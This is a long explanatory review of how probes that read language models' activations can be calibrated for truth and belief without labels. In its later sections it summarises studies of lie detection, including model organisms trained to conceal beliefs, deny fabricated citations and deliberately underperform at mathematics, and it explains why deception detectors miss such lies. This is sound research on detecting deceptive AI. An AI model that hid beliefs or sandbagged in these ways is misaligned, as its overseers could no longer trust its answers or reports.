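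In statistics, a known distribution can supply actual probabilities. In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, Wadekar and Soloff (2026) consider a researcher who runs many hypothesis tests, such as one for each of 1,000 genes. Each test has a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, and produces a p-value between 0 and 1. Nobody learns which null hypotheses are true, but when one is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.

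Suppose we test 1,000 null hypotheses, of which 800 are true. About 5% of the true ones, or 40, should have p-values below 0.05. If 160 p-values in total are below 0.05, then about 25% of them come from true null hypotheses. A calibrated method should therefore give those 160 tests an average probability of about 0.25 that there is no effect.

Wadekar and Soloff extend this counting to individual tests. They multiply the gap between each p-value and the next lower one by the estimated number of true null hypotheses. This product is a very noisy substitute for the missing label, but its average is approximately right, so ordinary calibration checks and isotonic regression work with it. When they applied the method to published results in psychology and neuroscience, they found that the q-value, a popular error measure, can be severely miscalibrated.

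The method requires independent tests, p-values that are uniform under the null hypothesis, and a good estimate of how many null hypotheses are true. For a probe, the closest equivalent would be the distribution of its scores on false statements. If a probe gives 10% of false statements a score above 0.8, and 500 of 1,000 statements are false, about 50 false ones should score that high. If 250 statements score above 0.8 in total, about 200 of them, or 80%, are true. The 10% is much harder to justify than the uniform distribution of p-values, which follows from the design of the test. The 10% has to be estimated from statements that people know to be false, and false statements among the unanswerable questions might score differently.

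### Several judges

If no single predictor deserves trust, a researcher might combine several. The earlier method for estimating annotators' error rates from their agreement also works for language models or probes that act as judges. Suppose that each judge has a fixed accuracy, the same for true and false statements, and that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

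2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three judges give three such equations with three unknowns. Writing m₁₂ for the left-hand side for judges 1 and 2, the solution for the first judge is

(2a₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

For example, if the three pairs of judges agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of statements, the judges' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming they do better than guessing. A researcher could use these accuracies to convert the judges' verdicts into probabilities, then calibrate a probe against them. If half of the statements are true and all three judges call one true, the odds in its favour are 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1, or a probability of about 0.99.

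Shared errors can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose judges A and B are each right 70% of the time, but learned from similar data and make mostly the same mistakes. Both are wrong on 25% of statements, and each is wrong alone on another 5%, so they agree on 90%. Independent judges with the same accuracy would agree on only 58%. Judge C is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, so C agrees with each of the others on 66%.

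| Judge | Real accuracy | Estimate that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 95% |
| C | 90% | 68% |

The method treats agreement between A and B as evidence that both are accurate, so it ranks C, the best judge, as the worst. When A and B call a statement true and C calls it false, the estimated accuracies imply a probability above 0.99 that the statement is true, but the real probability is 0.22. The error can't be detected from the three agreement rates, because three independent judges with the estimated accuracies would produce the same rates.

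A fourth judge would help detect shared errors, since four judges give six pairwise agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies. If only some of the judges share errors, the equations will usually conflict. But if every judge believes that bats are blind, their verdicts are the same as they would be if bats were blind, so adding more judges with the same misconception can't expose it. Language models that learned from much of the same text are likely to share misconceptions, and probes on a single model all read the same activations.

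*Align Before You Combine* weights its scoring systems equally and doesn't estimate how reliable each one is. The stated reason is that, without ground truth, there is no empirical basis for unequal weights.

### How anyone knows that the reference is calibrated

In the investment example, whether the projection helps depends on how accurate the reference is. If the real share of investments that double is r instead of 0.5, the projection lowers the squared error by 0.2r − 0.09. The reduction is 0.01 when r is 0.5 and zero when r is 0.45. When r is 0.4, the primary predictor's average was already right, and the projection raises the squared error by 0.01.

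Kong and colleagues prove a general version of their guarantee for imperfect references. The saving is at least

A − B√ε

where ε measures the reference's calibration error, A is the saving guaranteed with a perfect reference, and B reflects how far the projection moves the probabilities. Because of the square root, even a small error can cancel the guarantee. In the investment example, the formula guarantees an improvement only if r is within 0.0025 of 0.5, although the projection in fact helps whenever r is above 0.45. The formula is also of limited use without labels, because nobody can calculate ε.

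As a control, Kong and colleagues shuffled the answer options and used a reference that gave every option the same probability. With four options in random order, each position holds the right answer a quarter of the time, so this reference is certain to be calibrated. But it is almost uninformative, and it reduced the ECE only slightly, as the table of their results shows.

The base models were much more useful, but the evidence for trusting them came from labelled questions. Kong and colleagues say that users can rely on prior knowledge about a family of models or check the reference on a small labelled set. They calculated how many labels it takes to show reliably that a base model has a lower ECE than its post-trained version. The average was between about 50 and 200 labels in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and 750 in the ninth, Ministral-3 on CommonsenseQA.

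This check shows only that the reference is better calibrated than the primary predictor, which is less than the theorem assumes. In the ninth combination, the reference had an ECE of 0.135. The check also requires labels, and 100 or 200 labels are enough to fit a temperature or a two-parameter map directly to the probe. Using a reference makes more sense if it will correct many predictors, or if an earlier study has already checked it on similar questions.

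## Does calibration carry over to questions nobody can answer?

Whether a probe calibrated on questions with known answers stays calibrated on questions without them depends on what changes between the two. One kind of change is simple to correct, but experiments on probes and on models' stated confidence suggest that other kinds are common.

### What has to stay the same

A calibration map fitted on statements with known answers holds for new ones only if those with a given score are true as often as the original statements with that score. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this, as the earlier example of two worlds showed. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that, without an assumption of this kind, every method has a calibration error of at least 0.25 in some cases.

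A weaker assumption is that only the mix of kinds of statement changes, while the fraction of each kind that is true at a given score stays the same. Suppose the statements that a map puts at 0.8 are half geography, of which 90% are true, and half history, of which 70% are true. If history makes up 80% of the new statements at that score, the fraction that are true falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. A researcher can work this out without new labels by giving the labelled history statements more weight. But this requires labelled examples of every kind, so reweighting geography and history statements can't calibrate the map for statements about free will, which nobody can label.

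### When only the share of true statements changes

The correctable case is label shift, in which the proportion of true statements changes but the distribution of scores within true statements and within false statements stays the same. Similarly, a flu outbreak makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms.

Suppose a calibrated probe is tested on 1,000 labelled statements, 500 true and 500 false, and gives 100 of them a score of 0.8. Of those 100, 80 are true and 20 are false, so the probe gives this score to 16% of the true statements and 4% of the false ones. If it does so at the same rates on 1,000 new statements of which only 200 are true, 32 true statements and 32 false ones will score 0.8. The probability that a statement with this score is true has then dropped from 0.8 to 0.5.

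Bayes' rule gives the general correction in terms of odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

Here the old odds are 4, and the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.25, so the new odds are 4 × 0.25 = 1, or a probability of 0.5. The correction subtracts 1.39 from every raw score, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

The formula requires the new base rate, which unlabelled scores can supply if label shift holds. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, compare two ways to estimate it. The simpler one counts verdicts. If 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones score above 0.5, and 32% of the new statements do, then the new base rate π satisfies

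0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.32

so π is 0.2. The other method guesses a base rate, corrects every probability with the odds formula, takes the average as its next guess and repeats until the guess settles. It uses more of the information in the scores, and in Garg and colleagues' experiments it could have a squared error two to ten times lower. However, their guarantee for it requires a probe that was calibrated on the labelled set, whereas counting verdicts does not.

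A researcher can also estimate the calibration error on the new statements without their labels. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) does this by combining the labelled statements with the probe's scores on the new ones. In the example, 80 of the 1,000 labelled statements, or 0.08, are true and score 0.8. True statements are 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times as common in the new set, so the share of new statements that are true and score 0.8 should be 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032. In total, 64 of the 1,000 new statements, or 0.064, score 0.8. The frequency of true statements at that score is therefore 0.032 / 0.064 = 0.5, and the uncorrected probe is off by 0.3. Averaging such gaps over all the bins gives the calibration error.

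Popordanoska and colleagues tried the method on image datasets and on three more practical tasks, including spotting tumours in images from different hospitals and judging the sentiment of texts by different users. The estimates were reliable and improved when the researchers supplied the true base rates. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested the correction itself on text classifiers by resampling five datasets to change how common each category was. The strongest shift increased the calibration error on most of them, and temperature scaling with a bias term, followed by a base-rate correction, gave the lowest error for most systems. Neither study used probes, but the calculations require only scores and labels.

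### When the scores change their meaning

The label shift assumption fails if the probe's direction in activation space encodes a property that only correlated with truth in the labelled set. Suppose the direction encodes how authoritative a statement sounds. In the new set, 200 of 1,000 statements are true, as before, but half of the 800 false ones sound authoritative and get the same spread of scores as the true ones.

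The probe now gives a score of 0.8 to 32 true statements, 64 authoritative false ones and 16 other false ones, so only 32 of the 112, or 29%, are true. Together, the 200 true statements and the 400 authoritative false ones have the same scores that 600 true statements would have, so the estimated base rate is 0.6 and the odds formula raises 0.8 to 0.86. The correction moves the probability further from the correct 0.29, and the estimate of calibration error is wrong for the same reason.

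Unlabelled scores can sometimes expose such a failure. If label shift holds, the share of new statements that score 0.8 must lie between 4% and 16%, so a share of 20% would refute it. In this example the share is 11.2%, which fits a base rate of 0.6. The shares at every other score fit that base rate equally well, so no unlabelled data could reveal the failure.

Afrin and Shihab's experiments suggest that ordinary changes of task are not label shift. They asked eight small language models to state the probability that another model's answers were correct on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarising. For each model and each ordered pair of tasks, they fitted maps on one task and tested them on the other, giving 448 transfers. The table gives the averages on the new task.

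| Method | Labels from the new task | Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, unchanged | 0 | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling from the old task | 0 | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from the old task | 0 | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling plus base-rate correction | 0 | 0.437 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from the new task | 16 | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |

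When Afrin and Shihab artificially created pure label shift, the base-rate correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On the real tasks, the same correction made Platt scaling worse. Reweighting the labelled examples had no effect, because the texts of any two tasks were so different that a simple classifier could nearly always tell them apart. Each test used only 24 answers, so the ECEs are noisy and probably too high. The comparison is still evidence for collecting labels from the new area, even if only a few.

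Similarly, when a probe supplied the confidence, its ranking of answers carried over to unfamiliar questions, but rescaling confidence to its values did not. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained models to state the confidence that a probe on their activations would give them. Using only the probe's values to rescale the model's original confidence halved the ECE on familiar questions, from 0.096 to 0.047, but didn't help on unfamiliar ones (0.228 before and 0.233 after). Using only the probe's ranking lowered the ECE on unfamiliar questions to 0.145.

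*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) offers an explanation for why probes that predict whether an answer is correct perform worse on new datasets, especially those with long answers. Probes trained on those datasets still work well, so the activations still contain the information, but its relationship to correctness has changed.

### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

Researchers test truth probes by training them on one kind of statement and applying them to another. Most of these studies report accuracy or AUROC, which can show that calibration probably failed but not that it held.

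In an early test reported in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30B, using plain statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes did well on plain statements about a topic they hadn't seen. But when probes from three layers were tested on two sets of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six accuracies were worse than chance. Results were still poor after the researchers added the plain versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about another topic to the training data. A calibrated probe's verdicts are right at least half the time on average, so the probes that scored below chance were also miscalibrated on the negated statements.

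In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes trained on easy questions work on hard ones. They made 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 datasets. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the truthful "Alice" questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of the "Bob" questions, where the models made systematic errors. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, with 81% for addition and 40% for science questions. The study did not report calibration.

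More recent work attributes some of these failures to the language model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. Every probe failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but the probes succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is better than chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on exam and trivia questions.

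This study measured calibration on the questions but reports the values only in charts. Putting example questions in the prompt generally made the probes more accurate but often did not improve their calibration. The best-calibrated probe was the one whose design included Platt scaling. On trivia questions, it scored 80% of the model's answers above 0.5, and 64% of those were right, compared with 55% of all the answers.

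In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of statements instead of their logic, by adding typos, translating the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. For every model family and dataset, the AUROC fell steadily as the wording became less like ordinary text. It fell even on exam questions the model had answered correctly, and larger models were no more robust.

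Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered set, so the fall occurred because the activations themselves separated true from false less well, not because the probe was outdated. When that happens, the right probabilities move towards the base rate, and those from a map fitted on clean sentences may not move far enough. Unanswerable questions have ordinary spelling, but many are long, abstract or unusually worded.

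### When the language model is trained further

A probe can also go out of date while the questions stay the same, because further training of the language model changes its activations. For example, if every raw score rises by 1, the AUROC is unchanged, but statements that used to get a calibrated probability of 0.7 now get 0.86.

When a model is trained further, the drop in a frozen probe's performance varies widely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The researchers ran the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a linear map with a constant term between the two sets of activations. This restored the probes in all nine cases and needed no labels. But the map only makes the probe work on the new activations as it did on the old ones, so any error in what the probe measures will remain.

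Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked a probe that decodes which task a prompt has assigned to which name. During reinforcement learning, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from keeping the old probe.

Some other probes worked about as well after the model was trained further. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to versions with further training. The direction that separated harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one kind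 of probe for correct answers, trained partway through a model's training, kept an AUROC of about 0.75 until training ended, while the AUROC of another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

The closest evidence on truth probes is in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026). They trained linear probes on simple factual statements using the unmodified models, then trained the models on synthetic documents featuring an invented AI company. On unrelated factual statements, the frozen probe's AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.899 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.982 to 0.939 for Llama-3.3-70B. Nutter and colleagues note that the training might shift the probes' calibration, but they check this with AUROC, which would miss a shift that moved all the scores together.

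Their other results suggest such a shift occurred. They used the Qwen probe to score statements about whether people, places and objects exist. For real ones, such as Marie Curie and penicillin, the probe's average probability of being real fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The model's preference for the word "real" over words like "fictional" stayed at about 0.91 for real things, so the fall probably reflects drift in the probe. For made-up things, the probe's average rose only from 0.45 to 0.50, while the model's preference for "real" rose from about 0.06 to 0.60. A researcher who relied on the frozen probe would have wrongly concluded that the model had become less sure about real things, and would have missed most of the change in its answers about made-up ones.

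### Truth and informed opinion

Passing every test of negation, rewording and further training would rule out many simple explanations of a probe's success, such as detecting the word "not". But it would not show that the probe detects truth, because somebody knew the answer to every test question. On such questions, the true answer is almost always the one informed people accept.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties other than truth that would fit the usual datasets equally well, including "true and can be easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and objective fact.

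If some labels are wrong, the tests will even favour a probe that tracks informed opinion, just as they favour a reporter that imitates the labellers. Suppose informed opinion is right about 99% of the test statements. If a researcher calibrates the opinion probe against the truth on these statements, it will return 0.99 for whatever informed people accept. If informed opinion is right only 70% of the time on open questions, 0.99 will be far too high for those questions.

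Questions about popular misconceptions can test whether a probe tracks truth rather than common belief. They can't test whether it tracks truth rather than expert belief, because experts know that the misconceptions are wrong. Harder questions have the same limitation if the labels still come from experts. Mallen and colleagues point out that it is impractical to experiment on questions that experts really struggle with, because there would be no ground truth to compare with.

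### Questions settled after the probe is frozen

Time can supply labels that no expert had when the researcher built the probe. A suitable test would go as follows:

1. Collect statements that nobody can yet verify but that someone will probably settle, such as whether a published experiment will replicate, what an unfinished survey will find or whether a conjecture is true.
2. Write down exactly what would count as true, and ask experts for their probabilities.
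3. Freeze the language model, the probe and the rescaling map, and record the probe's output for every statement.
4. When the answers arrive, compare both sets of probabilities with them.

Calibration alone would not show whether a probe tracks truth or expert opinion, because a probe that only copies well-calibrated experts would also be well calibrated. A more informative test compares statements that the experts rated alike. Suppose the experts gave 400 statements a probability of about 0.7, and the probe scores half of them higher than the rest. If 80% of the higher half and 60% of the lower half turn out to be true, the probe has picked up something that the experts' probabilities missed. The 20-point difference would be more than four times its standard error of about 4.5 points. If 70% of each half turn out to be true, the probe may have added nothing to expert opinion.

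Existing but unpublished facts test this better than future events do, because a model might have evidence about whether an old experiment's result was a fluke, but it can only forecast next year's election. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting questions can also be checked later, but the study did not compare the probes with experts.

Even this test is limited, because the questions that get settled are not a random sample of open ones. They tend to be precise and practical to investigate, so a probe could be calibrated on them but not on vaguer questions. A researcher could partly address this by including questions that take longer to settle and checking whether calibration gets worse with the delay. The test would still exclude claims that no amount of waiting would settle, such as "Humans have free will."

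## Is there a belief in the model for the probe to match?

Nobody can label "Humans have free will" true or false, but a language model might still have a credence in it. On one view, a probe should therefore be judged by how well it matches the model's own credence. But it is hard to find out what a model's credences are, or whether it has any.

### Bets and payments

An experimenter can find out which of two statements a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. The experimenter can also learn what probability the person gives a statement by paying for forecasts according to their Brier scores, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe. The Brier score is proper, which means the person expects to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe.

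The scheme works because the experimenter knows that the person wants more money. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer predict the third. Actions alone are not enough to identify beliefs. Suppose one person gives rain a probability of 0.3 and counts getting wet as a loss of 10, while another gives it a probability of 0.6 and counts getting wet as a loss of 5. Both expect to lose 3 without an umbrella, so both will carry one whenever they count carrying it as a loss of less than 3. An observer therefore can't tell from their choices about umbrellas which of them thinks rain is more likely.

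Paying people in dollars sets the stakes for them, but a model has no use for dollars, and researchers disagree about whether models want anything. Smith and colleagues point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses about what drives an animal. There is no such list for language models. A chatbot's actions are also hard to separate from its speech. If it asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, no other behavior shows which statement it believes. Agents that write code or use tools offer better evidence, because they can act against what they say.

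A developer could reward a model during training according to its Brier score, but this would require known outcomes and would change the model. The trained model's reports might be good estimates of the truth without revealing the credences it had before training.

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look inside the model. Unlike psychologists studying people, researchers can read and edit every activation and restart the model from exactly the same state.

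### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Decoded credences should score well under a strictly proper scoring rule. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain a model's success. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly assumes that speakers are usually right about whether it is raining, though not about quantum computing. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on false text could reasonably believe falsehoods, but reasonableness is harder to test.

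Accuracy alone is too weak a requirement because other properties, such as acceptance by scientists, coincide with truth on the settled questions that researchers can use. A probe chosen for accuracy can also have the wrong scale. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 statements, and 70 of them are true. A probe calibrated to the truth will return 0.7, correcting the model's overconfidence instead of reporting its credence. In a footnote, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding a calibration requirement, using claims such as the one about the number of stars in the Milky Way.

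Coherence means that the decoded probabilities roughly obey the rules of probability and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. The decoding method must also work on combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe has found a belief, because many other features are also coherent, as experiments with contrast-consistent search showed.

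Combined statements can reveal errors of scale that negations miss. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in each of two unrelated statements and 0.49 in both together, and an overconfident probe turns these into 0.9 and 0.47. The probe's scores for each statement and its negation can still add up to 1. But if each statement has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, so the probe should give both together at least 0.8, not 0.47. A researcher could detect this overconfidence without labels if the model's own credences are coherent and the probe reads combined sentences correctly.

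Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. It matters most for unanswerable questions, because without it a probe's success on geography would be no reason to trust it on economics. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements can differ even between plain and negated sentences about cities. Uniformity doesn't establish belief either, since a probe might detect sentence length in the same way on every subject.

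Use means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by editing activations. Suppose a user wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If pushing the representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false" makes the model recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one, the model was probably using that representation. The test can mislead, because the edit might change the model's output without changing its belief. No one knows enough about how models produce outputs to specify the right effect in general, partly because honest and deceptive models both benefit from true beliefs but use them differently.

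### Credence from output probabilities

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define credence from probabilities that a model already computes. The researcher asks "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the answers that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", to get A. Adding up those that disagree gives D. Then

credence in p = A / (A + D)

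Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, other forms of agreement 0.06, disagreement 0.24 and evasive answers 0.20. Its credence is the probability of agreement divided by the total probability of agreement and disagreement, which is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7. Leaving out evasive answers keeps them from lowering the credence. Hofweber and colleagues also leave phrases such as "I am quite sure that p" out of the calculation, so that researchers can check separately whether the certainty a model expresses fits its credence.

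If we accept this definition, we can test the belief target one statement at a time, on any subject and without truth labels. The credences need not be coherent. If a model's credences for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1, Hofweber and colleagues count this against its rationality, but not against its having credences. However, they doubt that a model trained only to predict ordinary text has beliefs, because its internal states serve to match the text whether or not it is true. They think further training that rewards truthfulness can turn such states into beliefs.

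The definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, and they acknowledge that it fails for models that can lie, which are the models for which a probe would be most useful. The definition also treats any bias in a model's answers as part of its belief. The small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions would count as more than 50% confident in every conclusion, including the half that were invalid.

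A researcher could fit a probe to these credences where the model has no reason to lie, then apply it where the model might lie. This assumes that activations relate to credence the same way in both situations.

### Whether a model has one credence

Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by attributing the belief to it. Several attributions may predict equally well, and there may be no fact about which is correct. In their example, a person has left a keycard at home, and it may be indefinite whether they believe it is in the bedroom, on a flat surface or in a coat pocket. If everyday beliefs are this indefinite, a model may have no exact credence that makes a probe's output of 0.70 right and 0.75 wrong.

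A model's beliefs can also depend on the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to drop this identity, and they think its belief had really changed. The effect of prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty through role-play, was easier to reverse, since telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's output with the model's credence in the same context, not with an answer from another conversation.

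A belief might also have no single internal representation. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often makes a particular kind of attack because it searches through possible moves, although no part of the program represents it. If some beliefs are like this, a model's behaviour could reveal them even if a probe found nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein would be less willing to call them beliefs, since they think attributing beliefs to a model is much less useful if no internal representation meets their criteria for belief.

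### Labelling lies

Researchers can test a belief probe on lies, because a liar's statement differs from its belief. But to label a statement as a lie, they must already know what the model believes. The usual method is to ask the model a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and treat the second answer as a lie if it contradicts the first.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used this method to collect about 200,000 examples in 12 settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with more information about each case, about 25% changed. In one category, which tested whether models judged messages differently when the messages were presented as their own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

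Some contradictions were due to chance. Hints about the user's opinion sometimes changed answers at random, either towards that opinion or away from it, but every change towards it was originally labelled a lie. If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, two independent answers will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even if it never lies.

GPT-5's labels were not fully reliable either. Its agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% for games to 100% for sycophancy, with ten examples in each of these two categories. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

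They also trained models to detect their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. One possible explanation is that playing a role changes what a model believes. A model playing a drug company's spokesperson might sincerely believe the company's account of a recall, in which case the label "lie" would be wrong. Smith and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, the beliefs and goals behind such labels may be underdetermined. If so, more careful annotation would not fix the labels.

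A lie-detection contest in July 2026, in which the research group EleutherAI took part, made the labels more reliable by asking the model each question several times without pressure. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted an answer the model gave consistently. This reduces the effect of chance, but it favours questions on which the model almost always gives the same answer. We can use these labels to test whether a probe distinguishes belief from disbelief, but not whether a score of 0.7 matches a credence of 0.7.

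Success on such labels does not prove that a detector measures belief. EleutherAI's best method without access to activations had a second model answer the question itself and check the first model's claims against its answer. This method reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data, but EleutherAI acknowledges that it would miss a secret belief. A probe could also do well by tracking the truth rather than the model's belief. The five linear probes that EleutherAI tested were also unreliable on unfamiliar data, and each ranked lies and honest answers the wrong way round on at least one new dataset.

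### Models with verified beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build models whose beliefs they could verify. They first surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex.

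They then made 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters. Some believed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied knowing. Others denied that they made up citations or deliberately did badly at mathematics. To train each one, Cooney and colleagues

1. wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour;
2. collected the original model's reasoning and answers under those instructions;
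3. had another model make small corrections;
4. trained the model on the results with the instructions removed.

The finished models mentioned the hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

Since they had trained the reasoning too, they also tested whether the belief affected new tasks. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, a model that believed the user was a woman wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. Among the models with beliefs about gender, the older Qwen version showed the expected behaviour in 60% of new cases and the newer one in 78%. The models that hid their mathematical ability reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. We shouldn't expect 100%, because a model can often answer sensibly without using the belief.

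Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. One probe, named after Apollo Research, averages its score over the tokens of an answer. The other, Did-You-Lie, uses the activations when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The classifier uses the model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results for lies the researchers requested in a prompt and lies they trained into the model organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gets 0.5.

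| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Some of the fall in balanced accuracy probably comes from badly placed cut-offs. The researchers set each cut-off so that the detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The Apollo probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer 75% of the time. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 instead of 0.52. Changing the cut-off could not recover the rest of the loss, which comes from poorer ranking.

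The causes also differed between detectors. When Cooney and colleagues instructed ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did little better than guessing, so this kind of lie was hard for them to detect even without training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same test, which suggests that the probe's decline was caused by training the behaviour into the model.

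A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. More generally, they acknowledge that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so they could build test cases only from lies they could already detect in some way. A probe might do better or worse on lies they could not detect. Some of their labels may also be wrong, and the two base models are closely related.

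Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't justify high confidence about what a model believes, such as being at least 95% sure that it does not believe it has a certain goal. A detector that was right 65% of the time about both lies and honest answers would raise someone's confidence from 50% to only 65%.

A sincere falsehood poses a different problem, because the model's statement matches its belief and there is no mismatch to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that, in small models on a toy task, probes flagged a model trained to lie but largely missed one trained to sincerely hold the view it expressed.

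### Which beliefs move under challenge

Another way to test a probe is to see whether it predicts what a model will do. Dies and colleagues tried to predict which of a model's beliefs would shift when a user disagreed. They studied 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word definitions.

They used a calibrated version of the three-way probe sAwMIL. They counted a statement as believed if "true" had the highest probability, disbelieved if "false" did, and undecided if "neither" did. For each model and subject, the belief threshold t was the lowest probability of "true" among the believed statements.

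Two beliefs can have the same probability and still differ in how well they fit with everything else the model accepts. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. To measure this, Dies and colleagues paired each belief P with every other statement x that the model did not disbelieve. A second probe read sentences of the form "Given x, P" and estimated the probability that they were true. The stability of P is

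(number of statements x for which "Given x, P" scores above t) / (number of statements x)

A belief that stays above the threshold for 880 of 1,000 other statements has a stability of 0.88. The typical average was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for definitions and 0.71 for medicines. The probability of a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. After allowing for that probability, the models still tended to agree on which beliefs were unusually stable, although the statements or the measuring method could have produced some of this agreement.

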